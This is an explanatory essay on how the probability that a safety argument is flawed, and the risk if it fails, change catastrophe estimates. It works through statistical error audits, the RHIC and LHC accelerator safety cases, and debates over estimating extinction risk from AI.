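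Ord and colleagues found no reliable statistics on calculation errors in risk assessments, so they used hospital studies instead. Errors in drug charts affected 1.2 to 31 percent of administrations, depending on the study, with a median of about 5 percent. Of these errors, 15 to 40 percent were in the dose, so about 1 to 2 percent of administrations had a dose error. Hospital staff know that a wrong dose can kill, so these errors were made by people who were trying to be accurate.

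Risk analysts are probably better at arithmetic than hospital staff and have more time to check it. Ord and colleagues doubt that analysts are better by many orders of magnitude, and suggest a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake in a simple calculation. That figure is a judgment and is ten to twenty times lower than the hospital rate. A dose can also be wrong for reasons other than arithmetic, such as a misread label.

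Published statistics are a closer comparison. Many papers report a test statistic together with a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. Readers can recalculate the p-value from the test statistic and its degrees of freedom, so they can find some errors without the original data. In *Incongruence between test statistics and P values in medical papers*, García-Berthou and Alcaraz (2004) recalculated p-values for four volumes of *Nature* from 2001 and for 12 randomly chosen papers from the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ). They did not count mismatches that rounding of the published test statistic could explain.

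They found that 21 of 181 results in *Nature* and 7 of 63 in the BMJ were inconsistent, or 11 to 12 percent in each journal. At least one error appeared in 12 of the 32 *Nature* papers and 3 of the 12 BMJ papers. One *Nature* paper gave a p-value of 0.014 where the correct value was 0.0014. But of the 27 errors whose effect they assessed, only one would have changed whether a result was statistically significant, out of 244 results checked in total.

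A much larger audit, *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, found that 9.7 percent of p-values were inconsistent with their test statistics, and that 49.6 percent of 16,695 articles contained at least one such value. For 1.4 percent of p-values, the error was gross, meaning that it changed whether the result was significant, and 12.9 percent of articles contained at least one gross error. The rates of gross errors are closer to what q measures, but even a gross error may concern a minor result that doesn't affect the article's main conclusion.

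In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, the legal scholar Johnson (2017) applies two of these rates to the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. He suggests that the chance of an error in the safety case is something like one in ten or one in a hundred. One in ten is too high if it comes from the audit of *Nature* and the BMJ, because nearly all the errors found there left the significance of the result unchanged. One in a hundred is the top of the modelled range for retractions, which include those for fraud and plagiarism.

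The audit of *Nature* and the BMJ contained an error of its own. García-Berthou and Alcaraz had also found that some last digits appeared more often than others in published statistics, which they took as a sign of careless rounding. Jeng (2006), in *Error in statistical tests of error in statistical tests*, showed that they had used a test for continuous quantities, although a last digit can have only ten values. With a suitable test, the p-value for 610 test statistics rose from below 0.0005 to 0.69, which is no evidence of a pattern. By then, readers had opened the original paper more than 25,000 times. The count of inconsistent p-values did not depend on this test, but Jeng thought many of those errors were minor. Three of the 21 in *Nature* came from one small table that gave several p-values as 0.001, presumably to mean "below 0.001".

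Phillips and colleagues then collected another 190 p-values from *Nature* and combined them with the original 181. The last digits were uneven after all, probably because journals and authors prefer to publish significant results rather than because scientists make calculation mistakes. García-Berthou and Alcaraz had used a bad argument to reach a true conclusion about p-values, although their explanation for it was probably wrong. Estimating how likely a conclusion is to be false therefore requires an estimate of r as well as q.

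### How much does review help?

Most scientific papers have passed peer review, but reviewers miss many errors. *The Peer Review Process* describes a 1998 experiment in which Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper. No reviewer found more than five. Phillips and colleagues explain that reviewers seldom have the data and code behind a paper, and would not have time to check them anyway.

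Engineers who review a design in detail can also miss a simple mistake. In 2007 a magnet unit for the Large Hadron Collider exploded during a test because of a design defect that four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002 had missed. Johnson quotes the director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that built the magnet, who was "dumbfounded that we missed some very simple balance of forces".

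Suppose each of four reviewers has an even chance of finding a flaw. If the chances are independent, all four will miss it only one time in 16. If the reviewers share the same training and assumptions, later reviewers will tend to miss whatever the first one missed, and all four may miss the flaw almost half the time. It took biologists more than 30 years of repeated observation to correct their count of human chromosomes from 48 to 46.

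People also tend to reach the answer they expect or want. Ord and colleagues think this is a likely source of bias in risk models, since a project's advocates hope to find it safe and protesters hope to find it dangerous. A review of a risk model by someone who wants the opposite result may therefore be more useful than several by people who agree with its authors.

### Errors over many steps

Even if an error is unlikely at each step of an argument, it can be fairly likely somewhere in the whole. If an argument has n steps, each with an independent chance e of an error, the chance of at least one error is

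1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

If an argument has n steps, each with a small, independent chance e of error, the chance of at least one error is close to n times e. Ord and colleagues apply this reasoning to an argument about particle accelerators that has about 30 steps. If the chance of a calculation or modelling error is one in 10,000 at each step, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3 percent. At the rate they suggest for simple calculations, one in a thousand, it is about 3 percent.

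| Chance of an error at each step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 26.0% | 63.4% |

This also explains how a document can be very likely to contain an error even when each step is unlikely to be wrong. Ord and colleagues cite audits that found errors in around 88 percent of the spreadsheets that people use in their work. If a spreadsheet has 1,000 formulas, each with the same independent chance of being wrong, an average of one mistake in about 470 formulas would produce that rate.

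However, errors are rarely independent, since a careless researcher may make several in one paper. The psychology audit covered about 15 p-values per article on average. If every article had 15 and gross errors occurred independently, about 19 percent of articles would contain at least one such error. The actual figure was 12.9 percent, partly because errors tend to occur in the same articles and partly because some articles report many more p-values than others.

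Whether or not errors in different steps are independent, the chance of at least one error is no higher than the sum of the chances for each step and no lower than the largest of them. For 30 steps, each with a one in 10,000 chance of error, it is between 0.01 and 0.3 percent. Even 0.01 percent is far above a stated probability of one in a billion.

To get q from these figures, we also need to know how often an error changes an argument's conclusion. If one error in ten did, the 3 percent in the table would imply a q of about 0.3 percent. An error is more likely to matter if the whole argument depends on that step, and less likely if there is a second way to establish it. An argument's length alone is therefore a poor guide to q, since some steps may only check others.

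Each step in this calculation is something the analyst has to get right, so adding steps usually raises the chance of a flaw. Some estimates of the risk from AI instead multiply the probabilities of events that must all happen before a catastrophe can occur, and adding events to that kind of estimate usually lowers the stated probability.

### From error rates to a value for q

No one has a sample of extinction-risk arguments with known outcomes. If an argument gives a catastrophe a probability of one in a billion and the true figure is one in a million, the catastrophe will still almost certainly not happen, so years of safety would do very little to reveal the mistake. People can discover such a flaw only by examining the argument or learning something new about the subject.

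The available error rates come from other kinds of work. A safety report on a possible global catastrophe may receive far more scrutiny than an ordinary paper in biology or psychology, so its chance of a calculation error could be lower. But it may also have to extend a theory to conditions that nobody has observed, which makes errors of theory and model more likely. The audits of p-values provide almost no evidence about those errors, because a calculation can be correct even when the model behind it is wrong, as Kelvin's may have been.

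The evidence is therefore more useful for arguing against extremely low values of q than for choosing an exact one. Journals retract more than one in a million papers even without searching hard for errors, so anyone who claims that a long technical argument has only a one-in-a-million chance of a flaw would need to explain why it is so much more reliable than the scientific literature. Values between one in a thousand and a few percent are more plausible for careful technical work, but this range is a judgment based on imperfect comparisons. The audits provide no upper limit for an argument that depends mainly on predictions about politics or future technology, because most of its possible flaws are in the theory and the model.

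Some arguments also predict smaller events, which can test them better. Ord and colleagues recommend checking whether an estimate is compatible with the observed number of smaller, more common disasters. If a model of asteroid impacts predicts ten times as many small impacts as astronomers observe, we have reason to doubt its figure for large ones. A correct prediction for small impacts is weaker evidence, because the model could still fail at larger sizes. We can't use this test for a catastrophe that has no smaller version, such as one that would either destroy the whole planet or do no damage.

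## What did the reasoning show about particle accelerators?

Particle accelerators collide beams of particles at close to the speed of light so that physicists can study the smallest parts of matter. Two accelerators have raised fears that an experiment could destroy the Earth. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, collides gold nuclei. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the European laboratory CERN near Geneva, collides protons or lead nuclei at much higher energies. Physicists wrote detailed safety reports for both machines, and critics found flaws in some of their arguments.

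Physicists at Los Alamos had faced a similar question in the 1940s, when they considered whether an atomic bomb could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) describes how they concluded that it could not. They also mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction would spread in a more complicated way than their analysis allowed, in which case their conclusions might not hold. They were acknowledging early on what this report calls q, the chance of a flaw, but they gave no number for it. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly said later that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that calculation put it slightly lower. Kent found nothing in the analysis that could have produced such a figure. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked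 on the question, suggested that Compton made the figure up.

### Three feared outcomes

The first fear about accelerators was vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If a violent collision pushed a small region into a lower state, a bubble of that state would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

Another fear was that an accelerator could produce a strangelet, a small lump of strange matter. Ordinary nuclei contain up and down quarks, while strange matter would also contain strange quarks. A stable, negatively charged strangelet would be dangerous because it would attract positively charged nuclei, absorb them and grow, perhaps until it had converted the whole planet into a ball about 100 metres in radius. A positively charged strangelet would gather electrons around it, as a nucleus does, and do no harm.

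The last fear was that a collision would create a microscopic black hole, which would sink into the Earth and swallow it.

These fears reached the public in 1999, after the physicist Frank Wilczek discussed strangelets in *Scientific American*. He called a disaster "not plausible", but reporters took an interest, according to Johnson's article *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). Brookhaven's director then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the dangers.

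In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, revised in 2000, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues wrote that a strangelet disaster would require four things. Strange matter would have to be stable in large amounts, small strangelets would have to last long enough to do damage, their most stable charge would have to be negative, and a collision would have to produce one. The physicists thought each unlikely. Strangelets are cold compared with the collisions that would have to create them, so making one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. Using a model that they thought greatly overstated the danger, they estimated that a typical dangerous strangelet would appear once in 10⁴⁶ collisions. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years.

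### The cosmic-ray argument

These reasons depend on theory, but physicists also had an argument from observation. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been colliding with each other and with planets and stars for billions of years. If such collisions could cause catastrophes, we should see signs of past ones.

Piet Hut and Martin Rees first applied this argument to vacuum decay in 1983. They calculated that about 10⁴⁷ collisions comparable to RHIC's had already happened in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. Jaffe and colleagues divided RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions by this number and got a limit of 2 in 10³⁶ on the chance that RHIC would cause vacuum decay. Cosmic rays contain far fewer gold nuclei than iron nuclei, so the limit for collisions between gold nuclei was weaker, at 2 in 10²⁶.

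The obvious evidence against a strangelet disaster is the Moon's survival. The Moon has no atmosphere to shield it, and iron nuclei in cosmic rays have struck iron nuclei on its surface about 10²⁸ times without turning it into strange matter. But Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, pointed out a gap in this argument. A cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus on the Moon, so a resulting strangelet might fly off at almost the speed of light and break apart when it hit other nuclei. In RHIC, two beams of equal energy meet head-on, so a strangelet could come out slowly, survive and settle in the surrounding material.

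Dar and colleagues therefore looked for natural collisions that would also produce slow strangelets. Two cosmic rays of similar energy occasionally meet almost head-on in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would build up in the gas between the stars, and some would end up inside new stars as the gas collapsed. A strangelet would then consume its star, releasing enough energy to look something like a supernova. Astronomers see fewer than about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, so strangelets cannot be destroying stars much more often than that. The physicists calculated from this limit that fewer than one collision in 10¹⁹ produces a dangerous strangelet. RHIC was planned to produce 20 billion collisions a year, so the chance of disaster was below 2 in a billion per year.

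This limit depends heavily on which collisions can make strangelets. Dar and colleagues cautiously counted only collisions between very heavy nuclei at or above the accelerator's energy. With the same method, their safety margin for collisions between lead nuclei at the LHC was about 53,000 times smaller, which implies a limit of about one in 10,000 per year. They said the LHC would need a better argument. If collisions between iron nuclei could also make strangelets, the margin would be about 100 billion times larger.

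The limit they had called "fool-proof" for RHIC also had a gap. Jaffe and colleagues, who credited Kent and a critic named Walter Wagner with raising the problem, considered a strangelet that lasts longer than a ten-millionth of a second but far less than the millions of years a star takes to form. It would decay in space before it could reach a star, so the supernova record would set no limit on the danger, but in RHIC it would have time to come to rest and start growing. Jaffe and colleagues considered such a strangelet very unlikely, and noted that the gap did not make dangerous strangelets any easier to produce.

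### Kent's criticism of the limits

Kent objected to the conclusion the physicists drew from their limits. A limit of 2 in a billion per year is 2 in 100 million over RHIC's planned ten years. If the true probability were that high, the expected number of deaths among six billion people would be 120. He thought nobody would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and argued that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain death of the expected number of people.

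The table shows the limits for ten years of running RHIC, with the expected deaths if the true probability were equal to the limit.

| Evidence and assumption | Highest probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Supernovae, if a strangelet destroys the Earth quickly | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Supernovae, if it destroys the Earth over a billion years | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| The Moon, if iron collisions at lower energies can make strangelets | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
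| The Moon, if only collisions at RHIC's energy can, including iron | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| The Moon, if only gold collisions can, including at lower energies | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |

If only gold nuclei at RHIC's full energy can make strangelets, Jaffe and colleagues get no useful limit from the Moon at all.

The first version of the Brookhaven report gave limits ten times higher than the revised ones, yet it described limits of one in 10,000 and one in 50,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent later suggested how the physicists might have come to write this. If disaster at RHIC were almost certain, cosmic rays should have created about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or practically zero. The Moon's survival therefore rules out near-certain disaster. But if the chance of disaster at RHIC is one in 10,000,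 the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon is only one. The Moon's chance of surviving is then e⁻¹, or 37 percent, so its survival is hardly evidence against a risk of that size.

Dar and colleagues made a similar mistake when they wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. At a risk of 2 in a billion per year, the chance of disaster over that time would be 63 percent.

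After Kent wrote to them, the Brookhaven physicists removed the reassuring descriptions and said they would not try to decide what level of risk was acceptable. Kent thought this was an adequate scientific response but a poor public one. The government had authorised RHIC partly on the strength of the first version, and as far as he knew, the laboratory did not seek authorisation again. Kent's own paper mistakenly doubled the highest of the Brookhaven limits, and he corrected this in 2015, twelve years later, after a query from Johnson.

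Kent stressed that all these figures are limits rather than estimates. They are compatible with a true risk of zero, and if current theory is right, the risk is zero. In the formula for the overall probability, p may therefore be zero, but the flaw term qr remains. Ord and colleagues used an illustrative q of 0.3 percent for the supernova argument. With that q, the flaw term is at most 2 in a billion per year only if r, the yearly probability of disaster if the argument fails, is below about 7 in 10 million.

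### The problem of surviving observers

In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom published another flaw in the cosmic-ray argument. Ord and colleagues explain that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Even if cosmic rays destroyed almost every planet within a few billion years, the few left might still have inhabitants, who would see much the same evidence as we do.

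The problem is worst for vacuum decay. Jaffe and colleagues treated our existence as evidence that no decay had reached us, but nobody could exist to observe that one had. The supernova argument is less affected, since people on Earth could live to see strangelets destroy distant stars.

Tegmark and Bostrom closed the gap by considering when planets formed. If planets were often destroyed, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the history of the universe. The Earth formed fairly late, so frequent destruction is unlikely. They combined this reasoning with the Brookhaven analysis and concluded that the risk from accelerators was less than one in a trillion per year.

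RHIC had been running for five years by then. Ord and colleagues present the case as proof that experts can miss a flaw in an important safety argument. The flaw did not mean that RHIC was dangerous, since the repaired argument still gave a very low limit on the risk. But that limit depends on a model of planet formation, reasoning about observers and the Brookhaven analysis. If the chance of a flaw in any of these is one in a thousand, the flaw term exceeds one in a trillion unless r is one in a billion or less.

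### Three arguments about black holes

The black-hole argument for RHIC failed as a guide to later accelerators. Jaffe and colleagues had calculated a measure of gravity's strength that equals 1 when a black hole forms. It was at most 10⁻²² for a collision in RHIC, so small that they saw no need to refine the estimate. A separate measure, for the quantum effects of gravity, was about 10⁻³⁴, and they called values of that measure near 1 a "pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. Two years later, two teams of theorists showed that the LHC might be able to produce black holes if space has extra dimensions, because gravity could then be much stronger at very short distances. This was an error of theory, like Kelvin's, because the calculation was correct for the gravity that the physicists had assumed.

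In 2003, CERN responded with a report that relied on Hawking radiation, the energy that black holes should, in theory, give off. A microscopic black hole should lose its mass this way almost immediately. But nobody had observed the effect, and in 2004 a pioneer of the theory questioned it. According to Johnson, CERN then stopped relying on Hawking radiation alone and commissioned new work.

The result was a 2008 paper by the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano. Ord and colleagues describe it as three arguments, each covering the possibility that the previous ones fail.

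1. Several different physical theories predict that microscopic black holes decay rapidly.
2. If they do not decay, they should keep their electric charge. Cosmic rays would also create charged black holes, and the Earth would slow these down and trap them. Since the Earth has survived, they must be harmless. Only black holes that lost their charge could pass through the planet when cosmic rays made them but stay inside it when the LHC did.
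3. If black holes are both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or also destroy very dense stars. White dwarfs and neutron stars could trap the black holes that cosmic rays create, and would then last for much less time than astronomers observe.

The paper found that, with some numbers of extra dimensions, a black hole would need billions of years to become dangerous. With only one extra dimension, it might need just 300,000 years, so the argument that the Earth is safe then depends on the evidence from stars.

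In a talk, Mangano gave a figure of less than one in 10⁴⁰. Johnson first presents this as the probability of a disaster, but explains in a note that it is the probability that one particular white dwarf would have survived if the laws of physics made the LHC dangerous. The star's survival is overwhelming evidence that the LHC is safe if the model of how the star traps black holes is adequate, but the figure does not include the chance that the model is wrong.

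### Independent arguments and shared errors

Two arguments are independent if their flaws would have different causes. If each has a 1 percent chance of a flaw and each would be enough by itself to establish safety, the chance that both are flawed is 1 percent of 1 percent, or one in 10,000. With a third such argument, the chance that all three are flawed would be one in a million. This is why Ord and colleagues think the LHC paper is much stronger than any one of its arguments.

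The gain is much smaller if one mistake could ruin every argument. Let c be the chance of a shared error, and s the chance that an argument has a separate flaw when there is no shared error. For n arguments, the chance that all of them are flawed is

q = c + (1 − c)sⁿ.

Suppose each argument still has a 1 percent chance of a flaw, but 0.1 percentage points of that chance come from a shared cause. Then c is 0.1 percent and s is about 0.9 percent.

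| Number of arguments | All flawed, if independent | All flawed, with a 0.1% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1001% |
| 4 | 0.000001% | 0.1% |

With the shared cause, the second argument reduces q to about a ninth of its previous value, and the third and fourth barely lower it further. No number of additional arguments could bring q below 0.1 percent.

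Another way to see this is to ask how much we would trust the second argument if we learned that the first had failed. The chance that all three fail is

P(not-A₁) × P(not-A₂|not-A₁) × P(not-A₃|not-A₁, not-A₂).

If microscopic black holes turned out not to decay, physicists would have misunderstood something important about them, and might also be wrong about their charge. If the first argument has a 1 percent chance of being flawed, and the second and third each have a 10 percent chance once the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all three fail is 0.01 percent. That is a hundred times the chance for three independent arguments that each have a 1 percent chance of being flawed. The third argument adds the most protection if its evidence really comes from the stars, but it still needs a theory of how black holes with extra dimensions would grow.

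Kent raised the same problem for RHIC. The observational limits from the Moon and supernovae use theoretical assumptions about how strangelets form, move and decay, so an error in the theory could affect both the theoretical and observational arguments. That matters because someone could reasonably find the two arguments convincing together even if neither would be enough alone.

Links between arguments can also make a disaster less likely. In the models that Jaffe and colleagues describe, stronger forces between quarks would push strange matter toward a negative charge but also make it less stable, and a disaster would require it to be both negatively charged and stable. This is reassuring only if those models are adequate.

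The people assessing a risk can also be a shared source of error. The group that CERN set up to assess the LHC consisted of five physicists from its own Theory Division, including Mangano. Giddings expected to take up a visiting position at CERN. People who want an experiment to go ahead may be too easily satisfied by each argument for its safety, even if the arguments are otherwise quite different. Ord and colleagues recommend dividing an assessment between a "blue team" that tries to estimate the risk objectively and a "red team" that tries to show that the danger is real. The teams would repeatedly criticise each other's work.

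### How low would r have to be?

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the LHC without trying to guess the risk. They instead asked what someone would have to believe in order to accept it. The overall probability of disaster is at least qr, and a disaster would kill the whole population, then about 6.5 billion people. If l is the largest acceptable number of expected deaths, then

6.5 billion × qr ≤ l.

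They set l at 1,000 for illustration, so qr must be below about 1.5 in ten million for the risk to be acceptable. They then assumed q was only one in 10,000, although they thought it bold to put q much below one in a thousand after experts had missed the flaw in the RHIC argument. On these assumptions, the risk is acceptable only if r is below 0.15 percent.

Kent guessed that most people would accept fewer than about ten certain deaths for an experiment like RHIC. The table shows how low r would have to be to meet either limit.

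| Chance of a flaw (q) | Highest r for 1,000 expected deaths | Highest r for 10 expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0015% | 0.000015% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.015% | 0.00015% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.15% | 0.0015% |

These limits leave out future generations. Kent roughly estimated that 10¹⁷ more people could live if humanity lasted as long as the Earth. Someone who counted those lives equally would need r to be about ten million times lower still.

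The inequality shows that a defender of the LHC needs a reason to think that r is below 0.15 percent, but it doesn't show that r is above that figure. Ord and colleagues thought the safety report contained no such reason. They wanted a group that included people from outside physics to do further work on q, r and the acceptable number of deaths, but they did not call for a permanent ban.

### Why physicists called the risk negligible

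Jaffe and colleagues thought the case for RHIC's safety did not depend on evidence from the Moon or supernovae. Earlier accelerators had collided individual quarks at higher energies than RHIC would. RHIC would differ by colliding more quarks at once, but the physicists saw no reason for the laws of nature to change suddenly in conditions so close to familiar ones. They also expected strangelets to be easier to make at lower energies, where experiments had looked for them and found none.

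They also objected to worst-case reasoning, because someone who may choose any assumption, however strange, can get around any limit that evidence places on the risk. For a dangerous strangelet to be consistent with the evidence from both the Moon and supernovae, it would have to form only in unusual collisions, emerge at an unusual speed and last for just the right length of time, and each extra assumption makes the scenario less probable.

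Even if the supernova argument fails, a catastrophe would still require strange matter to be stable, negatively charged and possible to produce, and the physicists had separate reasons to doubt each of these. This is a reason to think that r is small, and a better reply to Ord and colleagues than quoting a tiny value of p. But the physicists' confidence about r comes from the same theory of quarks that supports much of the original argument, so it is weakest if that theory is wrong.

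Some defenders of the LHC gave worse reasons. The physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed joked that the collider had a minuscule chance of making dragons that might eat us, since quantum mechanics gives almost any event some probability. Johnson replies that nobody had objected to the LHC on those grounds. The critics were worried about a particular process that published theories suggested might be possible.

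CERN's descriptions of the risk also became more confident without new evidence. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". CERN's safety group, relying on their paper, wrote that the black holes presented "no conceivable danger", and CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then called the group's report a "proof" of safety. CERN's chief scientific officer told a magazine that officials had instructions to call the probability zero rather than very small.

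### What should a court do?

Several people asked courts to stop the LHC, but none of the cases led to a ruling on whether it was safe. A court in Hawaii, for example, dismissed one in 2008 for lack of jurisdiction. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, asked how a judge should decide such a case if a court did reach the question of safety. The judge could not check the physics, and nearly all the experts able to check it would have a personal interest in the outcome.

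Johnson proposed that judges consider four possible weaknesses, all of which bear on q: defective theory, faulty scientific work, credulity or neglect, and bias. In his later chapter he advised courts to look at the culture and incentives of the scientists behind a safety case, and at the case's complexity, because a long chain of reasoning leaves more room for judgment and so for bias. The history of the black-hole question gave him grounds for suspicion. CERN had changed its reasons several times without changing its conclusion, and John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on the safety report, told *Physics World* that such reviews were "a foregone conclusion". Ellis meant that the cosmic-ray argument always resolved the new concerns, and he added that people were entitled to see CERN demonstrate it.

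Johnson also suggested comparing what experts say about their own experiments with what they say about other risks. The physicist Lisa Randall argued that people could ignore the danger from the LHC because it was so improbable. Writing about the financial crisis, she warned that any risk assessment may rest on wrong assumptions, and that experts can be short-sighted and have conflicts of interest. She acknowledged the tension between these views but did not know how to resolve it.

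These tests can show a judge that q is higher than the experts claim, but they provide little evidence about r. A biased physicist may still be right. Johnson says that the ceiling on the risk from the LHC depends mostly on the chance that the safety assessment is wrong. This is true, but the ceiling assumes that a flawed assessment means certain disaster (r = 1), and the actual risk from a flawed assessment could be far lower. Signs of bias would therefore give a judge good reason to order an independent review, but the judge would need some evidence about r before concluding that the experiment was too dangerous.

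### What safe operation adds

The LHC collided protons at up to 8 trillion electronvolts (TeV) in its first run and reached 13 TeV in 2015, close to its design energy of 14 TeV. No disaster has followed, but safe years are very weak evidence about a risk as small as one in a million. By the rule of three, ten safe years would only put an upper limit of 30 percent on the yearly risk. Even this limit is open to the objection about surviving observers, since nobody would be left to record a sudden disaster.

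Safe operation is even weaker evidence against a slow disaster. A black hole that needed 300,000 years to consume the Earth might go unnoticed for a very long time, so we would expect years without visible damage whether or not one existed.

The machine can, however, be used to test the theories in its safety case. As Johnson points out, the LHC could show whether extra dimensions exist and whether microscopic black holes evaporate. If detectors saw black holes form and vanish, this would directly support the first of the three arguments and lower q. If they saw no black holes, that would be evidence that collisions don't produce them at the energies tested, but weaker evidence about higher energies. Physicists can only get this evidence by running the experiment, though, and they need to judge its safety beforehand. Kent suggested a partial solution for RHIC, in which more theoretical work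 and cautious experiments to test the new physics would come before the full experiment.

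## How likely is the catastrophe if the argument fails?

Whether the LHC was safe enough to run depended largely on r, the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument fails. Ord and colleagues considered r the hardest part of the formula to estimate, and thought few people would dispute that we know very little about its value. An estimate of r can be far off if we choose 50 percent because we know nothing, or use whatever probability we believed before we heard the argument.

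### Every route to the catastrophe

The probability r covers every way the catastrophe could happen, including ways the argument never mentioned. Suppose an engineer argues that a dam will almost certainly fail in the next big flood because its concrete is weak, and then discovers that her samples came from a different dam. She no longer has that reason to expect a disaster, but the flood could still wash away the foundations or pour over the top. If one in fifty dams of this type fails in such a flood, from any cause, r is about 2 percent.

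A failed safety argument does not make disaster likely. A reader of *Advancing Certainty*, a post on the reasoning forum LessWrong, pointed out that the Large Hadron Collider had not worked the first time, so some predictions about it had already been wrong. The reader added that the collider could surprise physicists in millions of ways without destroying the planet.

An argument can fail in several ways, and r is the average risk across them, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose a safety argument is flawed, with a 90 percent chance that the flaw is an arithmetic slip that leaves the risk at one in a million, a 9 percent chance that the model is inadequate and the risk is 0.1 percent, and a 1 percent chance that the background theory is wrong and the risk is 5 percent. Then r is about 0.06 percent, and theory errors account for 85 percent of it. Someone who wanted a better estimate of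 r should therefore study what would follow if the theory were wrong, even though that is the least likely kind of flaw.

### Why r is not 50 percent or the earlier estimate

Alexander started from 50 percent for an election, which is reasonable if there are two candidates and we know nothing about either. But 50 percent does not suit every question with two possible answers. If we gave 50 percent to every disaster we knew nothing about, vacuum decay, strangelets and black holes would each get 50 percent. The total would be 150 percent, which is impossible because the Earth can be destroyed only once.

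The earlier estimate, or prior, is a better starting point. One reader of *Advancing Certainty* argued that if a calculation is wrong, the prior should be about right. But an argument's failure can be evidence about the danger. Imagine 10,000 proposed experiments, of which 100 would cause a disaster, so the prior is 1 percent. The scientists behind each experiment write an argument that a disaster is impossible. All 100 arguments about the dangerous experiments must be flawed, because their conclusion is false. Suppose 900 of the 9,900 arguments about the harmless experiments are also flawed, and reviewers catch 90 percent of the flawed arguments in each group.

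Review passes 9,000 sound arguments, 90 flawed ones for harmless experiments and 10 flawed ones for dangerous experiments. The chance of a flaw, q, is now 1.1 percent, and r is 10 in 100, or 10 percent, which is ten times the prior. The overall probability is 0.11 percent, so the reviewed argument has lowered the estimated risk to about a ninth of the prior. Using the prior for r would have given 0.011 percent, which is ten times too low.

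The size of this gap depends on how common flaws are. If nearly all the arguments had been flawed, r would have been close to 1 percent, because we would have learned almost nothing from an argument's failure. For an argument that disaster is certain, r is instead lower than the prior, because every such argument about a harmless experiment must be flawed.

Evidence that does not depend on the argument can also move r away from the prior. The physicists at Brookhaven had several reasons to doubt that dangerous strangelets could exist, and most of these would still have held if the supernova argument had contained a mistake.

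### How much r matters

The table keeps q at 0.1 and shows how the overall probability changes with r for three stated probabilities.

| Probability if the argument fails (r) | Stated: one in a billion | Stated: 10% | Stated: 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.00001% | 9.0% | 89.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 9.0% | 89.1% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9.1% | 89.2% |
| 10% | 1% | 10.0% | 90.1% |
| 50% | 5% | 14.0% | 94.1% |

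Each percentage point of r adds a tenth of a point to the overall probability in every column. This matters little when the stated probability is 99 percent. But when it is one in a billion, nearly the whole result comes from r, and the bottom figure in that column is about 500,000 times the top one. A good value for q is therefore enough to make most of the correction to a very high estimate, but correcting a very low one also requires knowing the order of magnitude of r.

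The formula follows from the axioms of probability, so none of the objections to the method refutes it. The most serious objections are that r is a guess and that the stated figure may already allow for error. Both limit what a reader can use the method for.

### The value of r is a guess

If someone makes up r, the overall probability is partly made up too. Narayanan and Kapoor raise this problem for all estimates of extinction by AI. They say a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic only with past cases, a reliable model of how the event would come about, or her own judgment. They think AI offers no suitable cases and no reliable model, so only judgment remains, and judgments vary enormously. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 12 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 percent or less.

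We also can't use forecasters' records to find out whose judgment to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1 percent, so she overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Under the logarithmic rule, a common way to score forecasts, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show with 95 percent confidence that she was the worse forecaster. Under the Brier score, another common rule, it would take about a trillion. So if someone says that r is 1 percent when it should be one in a million, their record will never show the mistake.

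Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on these numbers. They argue that a state that restricts people's freedom, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, owes them a justification that does not rest on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible. One of their readers replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their claims that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. The reader added that a good policy should also work if the risk is high.

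Ord and colleagues put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to run the LHC. Probability theory does not settle who should have this burden, because that depends on what could be lost by waiting or by going ahead, and on who would bear the losses.

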